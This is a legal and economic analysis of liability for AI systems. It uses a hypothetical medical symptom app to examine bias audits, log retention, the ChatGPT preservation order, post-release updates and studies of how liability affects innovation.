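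The same method shows how much missing ethnicity data could affect a test of the symptom app. If the app missed the illness in 50 of 250 patients known to belong to the affected group, its miss rate for that group would be 20%. If there were another 100 patients whose ethnicity was unknown, the rate could be anywhere from 14% to 43%. New York required employers to test but did not ensure that they had the data to do it well, which supports pairing an equality duty with data rules that make testing workable.

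Some audits tested very little. The law allows artificial test data when there are too few real cases, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Auditors can also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and this exclusion mostly affected Indigenous applicants. The measure would need to change for a medical app. If the app caught an illness in 90% of the patients who had it in one group and 72% in another, the ratio would be 0.8 and would just pass, even though the app would miss 10% of cases in the first group and 28% in the second.

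Local Law 144 also puts its duties on employers, although vendors usually own the software and hold the data needed for a full audit. A British surgery has the same difficulty.

Enforcement has been weak. The law relies largely on complaints, and candidates can hardly complain about a tool they do not know is being used. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

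The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has focused early on algorithmic decisions. If he enforces the law vigorously, the next few years will be a better test of it than the first three.

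Federal policy is moving the other way. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attack on disparate impact law, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination law. Burrows, who used to chair the federal agency that enforces the law, notes that the protection remains in the Civil Rights Act. Weaker federal enforcement might make employers less afraid to publish a bad audit, but it also gives them less reason to fix the problems the audit finds.

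### Reform and enforcement in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of New York's audit law. The government announced a draft Equality (Race and Disability) Bill in 2024, but it centres on equal pay and pay-gap reporting, and it is not yet law.

Section 14 of the *Equality Act 2010*, which was still not in force in April 2026, would let someone claim for discrimination based on two characteristics together, such as being a black woman. AI can make errors that particularly affect people with such a combination. Stephenson cited a Home Office report on a police facial recognition algorithm whose rate of false matches reached 9.9% for black women. However, section 14 covers only direct discrimination, so bringing it into force would do little about a system that applies the same method to everyone.

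The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, a proposal from the federation of British trade unions, would give employers a reason to test. It would add a defence to discrimination claims, and tribunals would consider whether the employer had followed EHRC guidance on auditing AI systems before using them for high-risk decisions. Testing would then protect employers as well as create evidence against them. Employers would need their suppliers' cooperation to get this protection, so suppliers would have a reason to test too. But employers might buy the least demanding audit a tribunal would accept, and New York's experience suggests some auditors would sell it to them.

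The EHRC already has strong powers to gather evidence. Stephenson said it can examine the data behind a system's results if they look discriminatory. In 2022 the EHRC said it would monitor public bodies' use of AI for the first time and make discrimination by AI a major part of its strategy, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog to monitor how public bodies use AI*.

The EHRC lacks money. In 2012 the government set its budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. The government had not raised it by February 2026, though Stephenson expected a small increase for the coming year. She described the freeze as a 35% cut over ten years, during which the EHRC also took on new work such as enforcing gender pay gap reporting. Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the same hearing that it had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The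 government had said it would discuss future AI capacity with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had not done so with the EHRC.

The ICO may be able to do some of the technical work. Malcolm said that the Data (Use and Access) Act would let the ICO require a company to commission and pay for a report from outside experts on how it built and tested its system. The experts could measure the symptom app's miss rate in each ethnic group even if the developer had chosen not to. But the EHRC or a patient would still have to bring the discrimination case.

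## Deciding what to log and how long to keep it

Once an app is on sale, the log of what it told real users is often the best evidence of its faults. The developer has to decide how much to record and when to delete the records.

Besides the messages, the advice and the version in use, the symptom app's log might contain times, settings and what a nurse did with the advice. An app that runs on a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so nobody can reliably reproduce the conversation that led to an injury without knowing the version and settings.

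The same entry can support either side in a lawsuit.

| Log entry | How it could help the patient | How it could help the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages | She mentioned numbness and the app ignored it | She never mentioned numbness |
| The app's replies | It told her to rest | It told her to go to hospital |
| Times | She used the app while treatment could still have worked | She used it after the damage was done |
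| Version and settings | She had a version that often missed the illness | Somebody else had modified her copy |

The developer can also search thousands of conversations for patterns, such as patients who came back with worse symptoms a few days after the app told them to rest. But the conversations describe pregnancies, infections and suicidal thoughts, so a leak could harm even patients who got good advice.

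Hospitals have had similar experiences with electronic patient records. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, describe a lawsuit over an operation that left a patient quadriplegic. The patient's lawyers first blamed the surgeon, but a time stamp in the records cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been there throughout, so they blamed the anaesthetist instead. Records can also mislead, as when a radiologist in Arizona opened a patient's file to prepare for giving evidence and created a time stamp that made it look as if he had altered the file.

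### Rules on keeping and deleting logs

Data protection law encourages developers to delete logs. The storage limitation rule sets no fixed period, so a developer has to justify the one it chooses. It can keep a particular user's records if it needs them to defend a legal claim, even if she asks for their deletion, but the possibility of a claim is a much weaker reason for keeping all users' records.

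The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of high-risk systems to keep logs, although the EU has postponed the Act's duties on such systems. They must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers. But the six-month minimum does not apply if other EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*.

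The Act is also vague about what a log must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition. The symptom app's developer could argue that it complies by recording only when the app ran, its version and any errors, but a log without the patient's messages would be of little use to her.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time a patient has to sue. Suppose the developer releases the app in January 2027, and in March it wrongly tells a patient to rest. The minimum period for keeping that log ends in September. If she learns in 2029 that a defect in the app caused her injury, she has until 2032 to sue under the European Union's product liability directive. Her right to compensation would not finally expire until January 2037, or later if the injury was slow to appear.

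The directive does not require the developer to keep anything for that long. If a developer fails to disclose evidence, courts presume the product is defective, but that presumption probably doesn't apply to logs the developer lawfully deleted before anyone complained, or to tests it never ran. The patient could argue that the lack of logs breaches a safety rule or makes her case excessively difficult to prove. Both arguments are plausible, but no court has yet ruled on either.

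The law firm CMS points out that a defendant required to disclose evidence in an understandable form will sometimes help the claimant build the case against it. A developer that expects no penalty for deleting its logs therefore has more reason to delete them.

Great Britain has no general equivalent of the AI Act's logging duties. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that destroys documents to keep them out of a lawsuit, but are less likely to do so if the party deleted them years earlier on a routine schedule.

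### When keeping logs pays

Suppose the app causes £1 million of harm a year and injured patients have to prove everything themselves. Without logs, few of them can show what the app told them, so *q* is 0.2. With logs, *q* is 0.35. Keeping the logs costs the developer an extra £150,000 a year in compensation, plus the cost of storage, so it deletes them as soon as the law allows.

Now suppose courts presume a defect whenever the developer cannot produce the log. Without logs, the developer pays £600,000. Perhaps £450,000 of this goes to people the app injured and £150,000 to people it did not, such as someone who says the app told her to rest when it really told her to go to hospital. With logs, the developer can defeat the unfounded claims, but the evidence also helps a few more injured patients, so the total paid to injured patients rises to £500,000. If *q* is everything the developer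 pays as a share of the harm, it falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the logs save the developer £100,000.

Whether it keeps them then depends on what that costs. The table shows the developer's total yearly cost, including compensation.

| Rule | Deletes logs | Keeps logs at a cost of £40,000 | Keeps logs at a cost of £120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients must prove everything | £200,000 | £390,000 | £470,000 |
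| Courts presume a defect if the log is missing | £600,000 | £540,000 | £620,000 |

Data protection rules largely determine which of the two costs applies. Suppose the developer spends £20,000 a year on storage, security and answering people who ask for their data and, as before, faces a 1% yearly chance of a leak. If courts compensated only users who could prove distress, expected compensation would again be £20,000 a year, and keeping logs would cost £40,000. If courts instead awarded £100 for loss of control alone, close to the sum Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested, and half of the 200,000 users claimed it, expected compensation would be £100,000 and keeping logs would cost £120,000. The developer would then delete them despite the presumption. Generous compensation for data breaches can therefore cancel the effect of a liability reform meant to preserve evidence.

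Logs are worth more if they help the developer find faults. Suppose they let the developer prevent a fifth of the harm, and ignore the cost of the fixes. If patients have to prove everything, the developer pays 35% of the remaining £800,000, or £280,000, which is still more than the £200,000 it pays without logs. Even if storage were free, the logs would have to help prevent about 43% of the harm before keeping them saved the developer money. With the presumption, logs cut the compensation from £600,000 to £400,000, so the developer keeps them even if they cost £120,000.

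### Hospitals and electronic records

Miller and Tucker tested whether organisations record less when their records become easier to use against them. They studied 3,712 American hospitals from 1994 to 2007, a period in which 13 states adopted rules on electronic discovery, the exchange of electronic evidence before a trial. Before these rules, lawyers in malpractice cases had often agreed to leave out electronic material. The new rules generally gave it the same status as paper.

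The researchers measured how likely hospitals without electronic patient records were to sign a contract for them each year. They compared the change in states that adopted a rule with the change in states that did not, and adjusted for hospitals' size and finances and for other malpractice reforms. On average, 3.3% of these hospitals signed a contract each year. The rules reduced that by 1.1 percentage points, or one-third.

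Several checks suggest that the rules caused the fall in adoption. Adoption did not drop in the three years before a rule took effect. Hospitals became less likely to buy systems for entering doctors' orders, which produce medical records, but not financial software, which produces none. The effect was stronger in states with large payouts for the kinds of malpractice that electronic records could document. Small hospitals reacted more than large ones, perhaps because it was harder for them to afford the lawyers and computer staff that electronic discovery requires.

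The evidence has limits. Ten of the 13 rules took effect in 2006 or 2007, so the researchers could observe most states only briefly after the change. When they left out Illinois and Texas, the two earliest states, the estimated effect was about as large but less certain. Local legal and medical journals usually covered a new rule, and this publicity may have frightened hospitals more than the rule itself did. The study also measured only whether hospitals bought a system, so it doesn't show how much they recorded in it.

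The rules made existing records easier to obtain without generally penalising hospitals that had none. Montana, New Jersey and Utah even protected parties from the usual penalties if they lost electronic records through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. This is close to the case in which the app's patients have to prove everything, and the hospitals' reaction matched the calculation. The study cannot show how hospitals would have reacted to a presumption against those with missing records. Hospitals that avoided electronic records also still had paper ones, whereas an app without logs leaves only what its users happen to save.

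Electronic records can also help the defence. Miller and Tucker cite a survey of 41 malpractice cases in which nobody reported that an automated record had hindered the defence, although a critic objected that the survey ignored the risks created by the extra data. According to Cision's press summary of the research, *Malpractice litigation’s effect on electronic medical records (EMR) adoption*, one reason for hospitals' caution is that a "smoking gun" is easier to look for in the data than a "golden defense". Miller and Tucker want clearer rules on the use of electronic evidence so that hospitals can judge the risk, but they do not conclude that courts should exclude it, because it may help to identify careless treatment.

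### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

During a lawsuit, a court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and sought ChatGPT's logs to determine how often the chatbot reproduced the newspaper's articles. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it.

In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

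OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the publishers' demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and said it conflicted with the company's promises to users. OpenAI said it would hold the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their conversations. A company that fears such orders has a reason to record nothing, unless another law requires it to keep logs.

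In June, the district judge, Sidney Stein, declined to overturn the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the deleted chats would differ from the ones OpenAI kept, and a sample of the kept chats could mislead the court. The symptom app's remaining records could mislead a court in the same way if the patients who delete their accounts are the ones who got bad advice.

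The two sides later agreed to end the order. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI no longer had to save new chats after 26 September 2025 if it would otherwise delete them. It had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to 89 listed web domains. By then, the order had covered Europeans' deleted chats for more than four months because of a dispute over American copyright.

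The publishers also asked to read 120 million of the logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It then tried to hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order in the case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after a similar process, according to the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

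In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, including some that it deleted after Wang's order, and that it replaced more than a million chats in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals. They want the judge to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles, and to tell the jury so. This would work much like a presumption against a developer whose logs are missing. US rules normally allow such an instruction about lost electronic evidence only if the company intended to deprive the other side of it.

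These are one side's allegations. In early November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of it without a trial. Even these well-funded publishers waited more than 16 months after the first lawsuit for a preservation order. Few injured patients could afford a similar legal fight, so they depend much more on what the developer keeps by default.

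### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The symptom app injures 20 of its 200,000 users a year, or one in 10,000. Keeping every conversation for ten years would put many people's privacy at risk to preserve evidence for a few. Developers can reduce that risk in several ways, but each loses some of the evidence or adds a cost.

The developer can pseudonymise its logs by replacing names with codes and holding the key separately, so that a stolen log is harder to link to anyone. Suppose this costs £20,000 a year and cuts the expected compensation for leaks from £100,000 to £30,000. With another £20,000 for storage and security, keeping logs would cost £70,000 instead of £120,000, which is less than the £100,000 they save under the presumption.

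The developer needs the key to find a particular patient's record, and storage limitation still applies for as long as it keeps the key. Destroying the key would help with privacy, but the log might then be useful only for finding faults. People also reveal who they are in what they type, so removing names may not be enough, and removing too much ruins the evidence. OpenAI first produced its 20 million chats with 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at over a thousand per chat. According to the News Plaintiffs, she called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version a few weeks later.

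The developer could keep full conversations for a year, and then only the main symptoms, the advice and the version number until the deadline for bringing a claim passes. It could keep each old version of the app even longer, since the software should contain little or no user data. A patient who had saved her own messages could then ask an expert to run them through the version she used.

The AI Act has a rough form of tiering. According to the software company Flux Point Studios, developers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months. The weakness of tiering is that somebody has to decide in advance which details matter. For example, if a summary leaves out numbness a patient mentioned, it could make a bad answer look reasonable.

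An independent organisation could hold encrypted logs and release a record only to the patient concerned or to a court. The developer could not delete or alter a record after learning of an injury. The New York Times case shows why claimants might want this. The publishers had to inspect OpenAI's training data in an environment that OpenAI controlled, and they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines.

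A custodian holding several companies' health records would be an attractive target for hackers, and the developer would still need some access to look for faults. If patients have to prove every part of their claim, a developer has no financial reason to pay a custodian to preserve evidence against it. The law would have to require custody or penalise missing logs.

The developer could delete conversations on a short schedule but keep the relevant ones when something suggests harm, such as a complaint, a report from a hospital or a patient's request for her data. American companies already have to stop routinely deleting relevant records once they expect a lawsuit. The agreement to keep saving chats from 89 domains instead of from every user was a similar compromise.

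This is probably the cheapest option and exposes the fewest users, but it fails patients who discover the problem late. If five of the 14 people who find out about the app's role complain within six months, the developer will have deleted the other nine's logs. The app could catch some of these cases by asking users how they are a few weeks after giving advice and keeping the logs of those who have been in hospital. But if a developer faces a presumption of defect only for logs it deleted after a warning, it has a reason not to ask. Extending the presumption to any log deleted within, say, three years would remove that reason, but the developer would have to keep far more conversations from people who were never harmed.

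## Deciding whether to fix a system after release

An app can become dangerous after release even if its developer tested it well. Suppose the symptom app works well when it goes on sale in January 2027. In 2029 a new weight-loss drug becomes popular, and its side effects hide the early signs of a serious illness. The software has not changed, but it now tells people to rest when they need to go to hospital.

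New attacks, new uses and continued learning can have the same effect. An attacker might find a way to make the app ignore certain symptoms. Surgeries might start using it for toddlers. If the app learns from users' ratings, it might gradually start telling more people to rest, because most users would rather hear that than be sent to hospital.

The developer can usually deal with these dangers through an update. Its incentive to do so depends largely on whether the law judges a product only as it was on the day it was supplied, or continues to judge it for as long as the developer can change it.

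### Faults at supply and later dangers

Under the UK's *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, courts assess a product as of the day the producer supplied it. A downloaded app probably falls outside the Act, but a home health monitor that contains the same software is covered. A court has to consider what safety people were entitled to expect when the producer supplied the monitor, and the producer has a defence if the defect did not exist then. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) gives the example of a car maker, which is not liable for a defect that did not exist when it made and sold the car.

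So a patient has a claim if the monitor missed her illness from the start, but probably not if it began missing it because of the new drug. Her case is stronger if an attacker caused the harm, since she can argue that the weakness the attacker exploited was in the software all along. The producer might then rely on the development risks defence, which under the Act also depends on what was known at the time of supply.

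The Act may not cover an update that makes a safe monitor dangerous. The producer can argue that the defect arose after the sale, and the update itself, sent over the internet, probably does not count as goods.

The Act does give the company a reason to fix monitors it has not yet sold, because a court judges each monitor as of the date it was supplied. Once the company has written the fix, sending it to monitors it has already sold costs little. The gap is therefore most serious when the company has stopped selling that type of monitor.

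It can also be hard to say when an AI system became defective. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that AI products exhibit "behavior" rather than the static conditions of traditional products, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). The app whose advice drifted could be seen as safe at first and defective later, or as defective from the start because its developer designed it to learn from ratings. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) takes the second view of dangerous learning under the EU's product liability directive, so the manufacturer could not argue that the defect arose after release.

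The European Union's directive goes further and also makes a manufacturer liable for later defects in software it still controls, including a missing safety update. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else, so a developer cannot end its liability just by announcing that it no longer supports the app. The development risks defence also depends partly on what anyone could have discovered while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The developer would struggle to use the defence once doctors had published the new drug's effects.

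### When an update pays

Suppose the new drug leads the app to cause 20 injuries a year, or £1 million of harm. An update that costs £300,000 a year to develop and maintain would cut the injuries to 8 and avoid £600,000 of harm, the same amount as the safety work in the original example.

| Rule | Developer's yearly cost if it leaves the danger | Developer's yearly cost if it updates |
|---|---|---|
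| Liability only for faults present at supply | £0 | £300,000 |
| Negligence, with *q* at 0.2 | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| EU directive, with *q* at 0.6 | £600,000 | £540,000 |

Under the first rule, the developer saves no compensation by updating, so it leaves the danger in place. Under the EU directive, the £300,000 update saves it £360,000 in compensation, a net gain of £60,000.

The directive has a weakness if users have to install the update themselves. Its recitals exclude liability where the owner of a product fails to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied. If half the users ignore the update, 14 people are injured each year instead of 8, but the developer owes compensation only to the 4 injured people who had installed it. The developer's total cost is £420,000, compared with £540,000 if the update had installed itself. A court might fix this weakness by holding that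 people are entitled to expect a medical product to update automatically. This isn't a problem for an app that runs on the developer's servers, because every user gets the new version at once.

Some advocates for businesses have objected to how long this liability lasts. Harta, an analyst at the think tank cep, wanted uniform rules and criticised the 2022 proposal because companies might have to provide updates for up to ten years, while the EU's planned Cyber Resilience Act required only five.

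The directive makes the manufacturer pay for injuries that an update would have prevented, but it does not require anyone to supply updates, and paying is sometimes the better choice. If only a tenth of the app's users remained after eight years, the danger would cause £100,000 of harm a year, and spending £300,000 to reduce it would not be worthwhile. The developer would have a reason to retire the old version and move its users to a newer one.

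The Cyber Resilience Act does impose duties directly. Martin reports that most take effect in December 2027, and that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own safety rules, so it will probably not cover the symptom app. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was before the House of Lords in October 2026. In its current form, it would impose no obligations on software developers.

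### What negligence adds

Injured people can also sue in negligence, and a manufacturer's duty of care does not end when it sells the product. In 1978 the High Court found British Leyland negligent because it knew that wheels were coming off one of its car models and failed to warn the owners. A developer that knows about the new drug and does nothing is in a similar position.

As with safety work before release, negligence liability makes the update worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.3, higher than the 0.2 used earlier for a downloaded app in England. A patient might be more likely to win if she can show that the developer ignored complaints.

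Negligence law can also require a developer to warn users when no fix is ready. Telling users of the new drug to see a doctor, whatever the app advises, might cost £10,000 and prevent a quarter of the injuries. A developer that waited six months for a perfect update without warning users could be liable for the delay.

A negligence claim is weaker if the developer never checks what happens to its users, because a patient then has to prove that a reasonable developer would have checked.

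### Updates that restart the clock

Under the EU directive, a patient's right to compensation normally expires after ten years, but a substantial modification restarts that period. DataGuidance explains that a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can restart it.

This could deter a company from making a large fix to an old product. Suppose the danger appears in January 2033, six years after the monitor's release. The update would save the developer £60,000 a year until claims expire in January 2037, or £240,000 in total. But if the update restarts the clock, the developer faces six more years of claims. The eight injuries that remain after the fix would cost it £240,000 a year over that period, or £1.44 million in total, so it would not release the update.

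That calculation assumes everyone keeps their monitor for 16 years. If only a tenth of the monitors were still in use after 2037, the extra claims would come to £144,000, less than the £240,000 saved, so the developer would update.

A fix that only makes the product safer should not restart the clock, because a modification normally counts as substantial only if it increases the risk or changes the type of danger. Fixes that solve one problem but create another are harder to classify. For example, retraining the app to recognise the illness in people who take the new drug might make it miss something else.

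Developers can reduce this uncertainty by planning for updates before release. Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that the developer planned and had assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act calls for Commission guidance on substantial modifications, and the text Prighter reproduces refers to minor security updates that do not qualify as such.

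Restarting the time limit for claims also makes sense when a change adds danger. Otherwise, a patient injured in December 2036 by a recklessly added new feature would have about a month to sue. The Law Commission has proposed a similar restart for the UK when a producer substantially modifies a product. The Commission could protect safety fixes by stating that an update that only reduces risk does not restart the time limit, or by restarting it only for harm that the modification causes.

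The deterrent may be greatest for apps released before 9 December 2026, which stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification brings them under the new ones. Suppose the old rules leave the developer liable only in negligence, and *q* is 0.4. The developer would rather spend £300,000 on an update than pay £400,000 in compensation. But if the update counts as a substantial modification, the developer also becomes strictly liable for the remaining injuries. Updating would then cost £540,000 in total, which is more than the £400,000 in compensation, so the developer leaves the app as it is.

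### Using the fix as evidence

Companies also worry that fixing a product amounts to admitting that it was defective. Under the UK's 1987 Act, however, a court does not have to infer a defect merely because the producer later supplied a safer product. The EU directive has a similar rule, which also covers updates.

Long before software, English judges held that improving safety after an accident does not in itself prove earlier negligence. In a railway case in 1869, Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". American federal courts go further and exclude evidence of later safety measures when a claimant offers it to prove negligence or a defect, though they may admit it for other purposes.

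In English and EU courts, though, a patient can still use the fix alongside other evidence. A software fix can be unusually strong evidence because an expert can enter the patient's messages into both the old and new versions. If the old version outputs "rest" and the new one outputs "go to hospital", she has shown that better advice was possible and is much closer to proving that the fault caused her injury.

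Suppose this raises *q* from 0.6 to 0.7 for the 20 people injured in the year before the update. The developer then pays them an extra £100,000. The update saves £60,000 a year, so recovering that money takes 20 months. A company that expects to replace the app within a year might therefore leave the fault in place. But its engineers' messages about the fault may come out in court anyway, and those messages would look worse if the company had done nothing.

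The American approach would remove the disincentive to fix a system, but it would disadvantage people who were already injured. A narrower rule could stop courts from treating a fix as an admission while still letting experts compare the system before and after the fix to establish causation.

The directive also gives companies a reason to fix faults quietly. Courts must take into account any product recall or other relevant safety intervention, whether by an authority or by the company. A developer that announces a safety recall therefore gives claimants more evidence than one that lists "improved advice" among 30 other changes. A quiet fix protects future patients just as well, but those already injured may never learn that the app was at fault. A duty to notify them would help, though it would make fixing the fault more expensive.

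### Monitoring users

A developer cannot fix a danger it does not know about, and much of the evidence is in its users' conversations. By monitoring these conversations, it could notice that many of the people who got worse were taking the new drug, or that doctors' surgeries were entering the ages of two-year-olds.

Suppose the developer would learn of the new danger after 12 months from complaints, but after three with monitoring. Updating nine months sooner prevents £450,000 of harm. If *q* is 0.6, the developer saves £270,000 in compensation but spends £225,000 more on the update, so it gains £45,000. Monitoring is worthwhile for the developer if it costs £40,000, but not if privacy rules raise the cost to £60,000. It would still be worthwhile for society at that cost, because the earlier fix yields a social gain of £225,000 before paying for the monitoring.

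Data protection law allows developers to read people's health data only if they can justify it, and the justification is stronger for some products than for others. Medical device rules in the UK and the EU require manufacturers to monitor safety after release, and data protection law has an exception, subject to conditions, for keeping medical devices safe. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain may not be able to rely on either the monitoring requirement or the exception.

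The UK's 2025 data reforms created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. An organisation using data for one of these purposes no longer has to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. This could make it easier for a chatbot company to look for fraud or for signs that a child is in danger. The company still needs a separate exception if it uses health data.

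Monitoring can also make a product less safe if it makes people afraid to share relevant information. Someone who thinks a stranger may read her messages might not mention the pregnancy or drug use that explains her symptoms. The developer can limit this by having software search pseudonymised conversations for patterns and letting staff open a conversation only when the software finds a likely injury.

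### Whether human reviewers catch errors

While the developer prepares an update, it or the surgery can have a nurse check the app's advice. The law on automated decisions encourages such reviews, but they help patients only if the nurse notices when the app is wrong.

The evidence is mixed. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%, so even experts often followed bad advice.

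In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported better results from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and a technical fault had made some scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They may have done better than the radiologists because they had other information about the families. A nurse who speaks to the patient is therefore likely to catch more errors than one who only reads the app's summary.

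Suppose the developer pays £200,000 a year for nurses to check the app's advice. If the nurses caught 45% of the dangerous errors, they would prevent £450,000 of harm and, with *q* at 0.6, save the developer £270,000. If they caught only 20%, they would save the developer £120,000, which is less than the checking costs, so it would do better without them. These rates come from a different task, but they show why a rule that only requires a human reviewer may achieve little. A regulator could instead ask the developer to slip known errors into the nurses' work and measure how many they catch.

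Human review can also make it harder for patients to claim compensation. The European Law Institute points out that causation may be difficult to prove when a system's output only prompted a human to make the harmful decision. If the nurse would have told the patient to rest anyway, the app's mistake did not cause the harm.

Who employs the nurse may matter too. The EU directive covers software but not services, and the institute tentatively suggests four questions for telling them apart. One is who mainly oversees and assesses the output. If the developer's own nurses check every answer, the developer can better argue that it is selling a health service, not a product. The answers to the other questions, such as who types in the information, still suggest a product. Even if a court decided that it was a service, the developer might remain liable as the manufacturer of software it made for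 its own use. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on whether that applies when software and service are so closely connected.

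## What past changes in the law did to safety and innovation

The symptom app's figures are invented, but researchers have measured what companies did after real changes in liability and data protection law. Most of the liability evidence comes from American medical devices, because public records show who sued whom, which products companies tried to sell and, less reliably, who was hurt. The results support several predictions in earlier sections. But researchers have rarely measured safety work directly, and usually have to infer it from counts of patents, products or apps.

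### Liability and research

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Liability raised research and development spending as a share of sales by 15% when those costs were average, but reduced innovation when they were very high.

The symptom app can produce the same pattern. Suppose it earns £600,000 a year before the developer pays for safety work or compensation. With *q* at 0.6, the developer does the safety work, pays £540,000 in total and keeps £60,000. With *q* at 1, even a careful developer pays £700,000, more than the app earns, so it withdraws the app.

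However, Viscusi and Moore compared companies that already had different liability costs, rather than observing a change in the law. Innovative companies may attract more claims because they sell unfamiliar products. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi reports that industries with many patents had high liability costs relative to sales, but says that cause and effect are hard to separate. He suspects that courts dislike new technology. Research spending is also a loose measure of safety, since a company can spend it on making a product cheaper or more popular.

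Later researchers looked for legal changes that affected some companies and not others. Some US states, for example, capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduced what patients could win from careless doctors. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) matched medical device patents from 1985 to 2005 to the states where the inventors lived. Galasso and Luo's summary for the Cato Institute reports that patenting was about 14% lower where a cap applied. The effect was strongest in fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim.

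Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that reduce the risk of injury, so a cap on damages shrinks the market for those devices. Doctors are the deployers here, and their liability gave device makers a reason to innovate. Similarly, a surgery that has to pay for missed diagnoses could offer more for an app that misses fewer, if it can tell which app that is.

The main weakness is that a patent does not make anyone safer until somebody uses the invention. Inventors also sell to doctors in other states, so it is harder to isolate the effect of one state's law. The caps did not seem to change the number of inventions of the highest or lowest quality, so the 14% may overstate what patients lost.

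### When suppliers stopped selling

In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont supplied a polymer to Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which still had money. The number of lawsuits naming DuPont rose from 17 in 1989 to 135 in 1994. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced a similar rise in lawsuits. Raw-material companies then began refusing to supply any kind of implant, including kinds that had caused no such trouble.

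In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied how this affected implants other than jaw and breast implants. They compared patents for these implants with patents for medical devices that are not implants, from 1985 to 1995. In their 2019 draft, they estimated that implant patents fell by 36%. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. DuPont's own research on polymers did not decline, probably because implants were a small part of its business.

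Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and their material was not defective. Implant patents recovered over the next four or five years. The exemption may have helped, but by then implant makers had also found other materials and promised to cover their suppliers' legal costs. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence that liability affects innovation than the earlier fall in patents.

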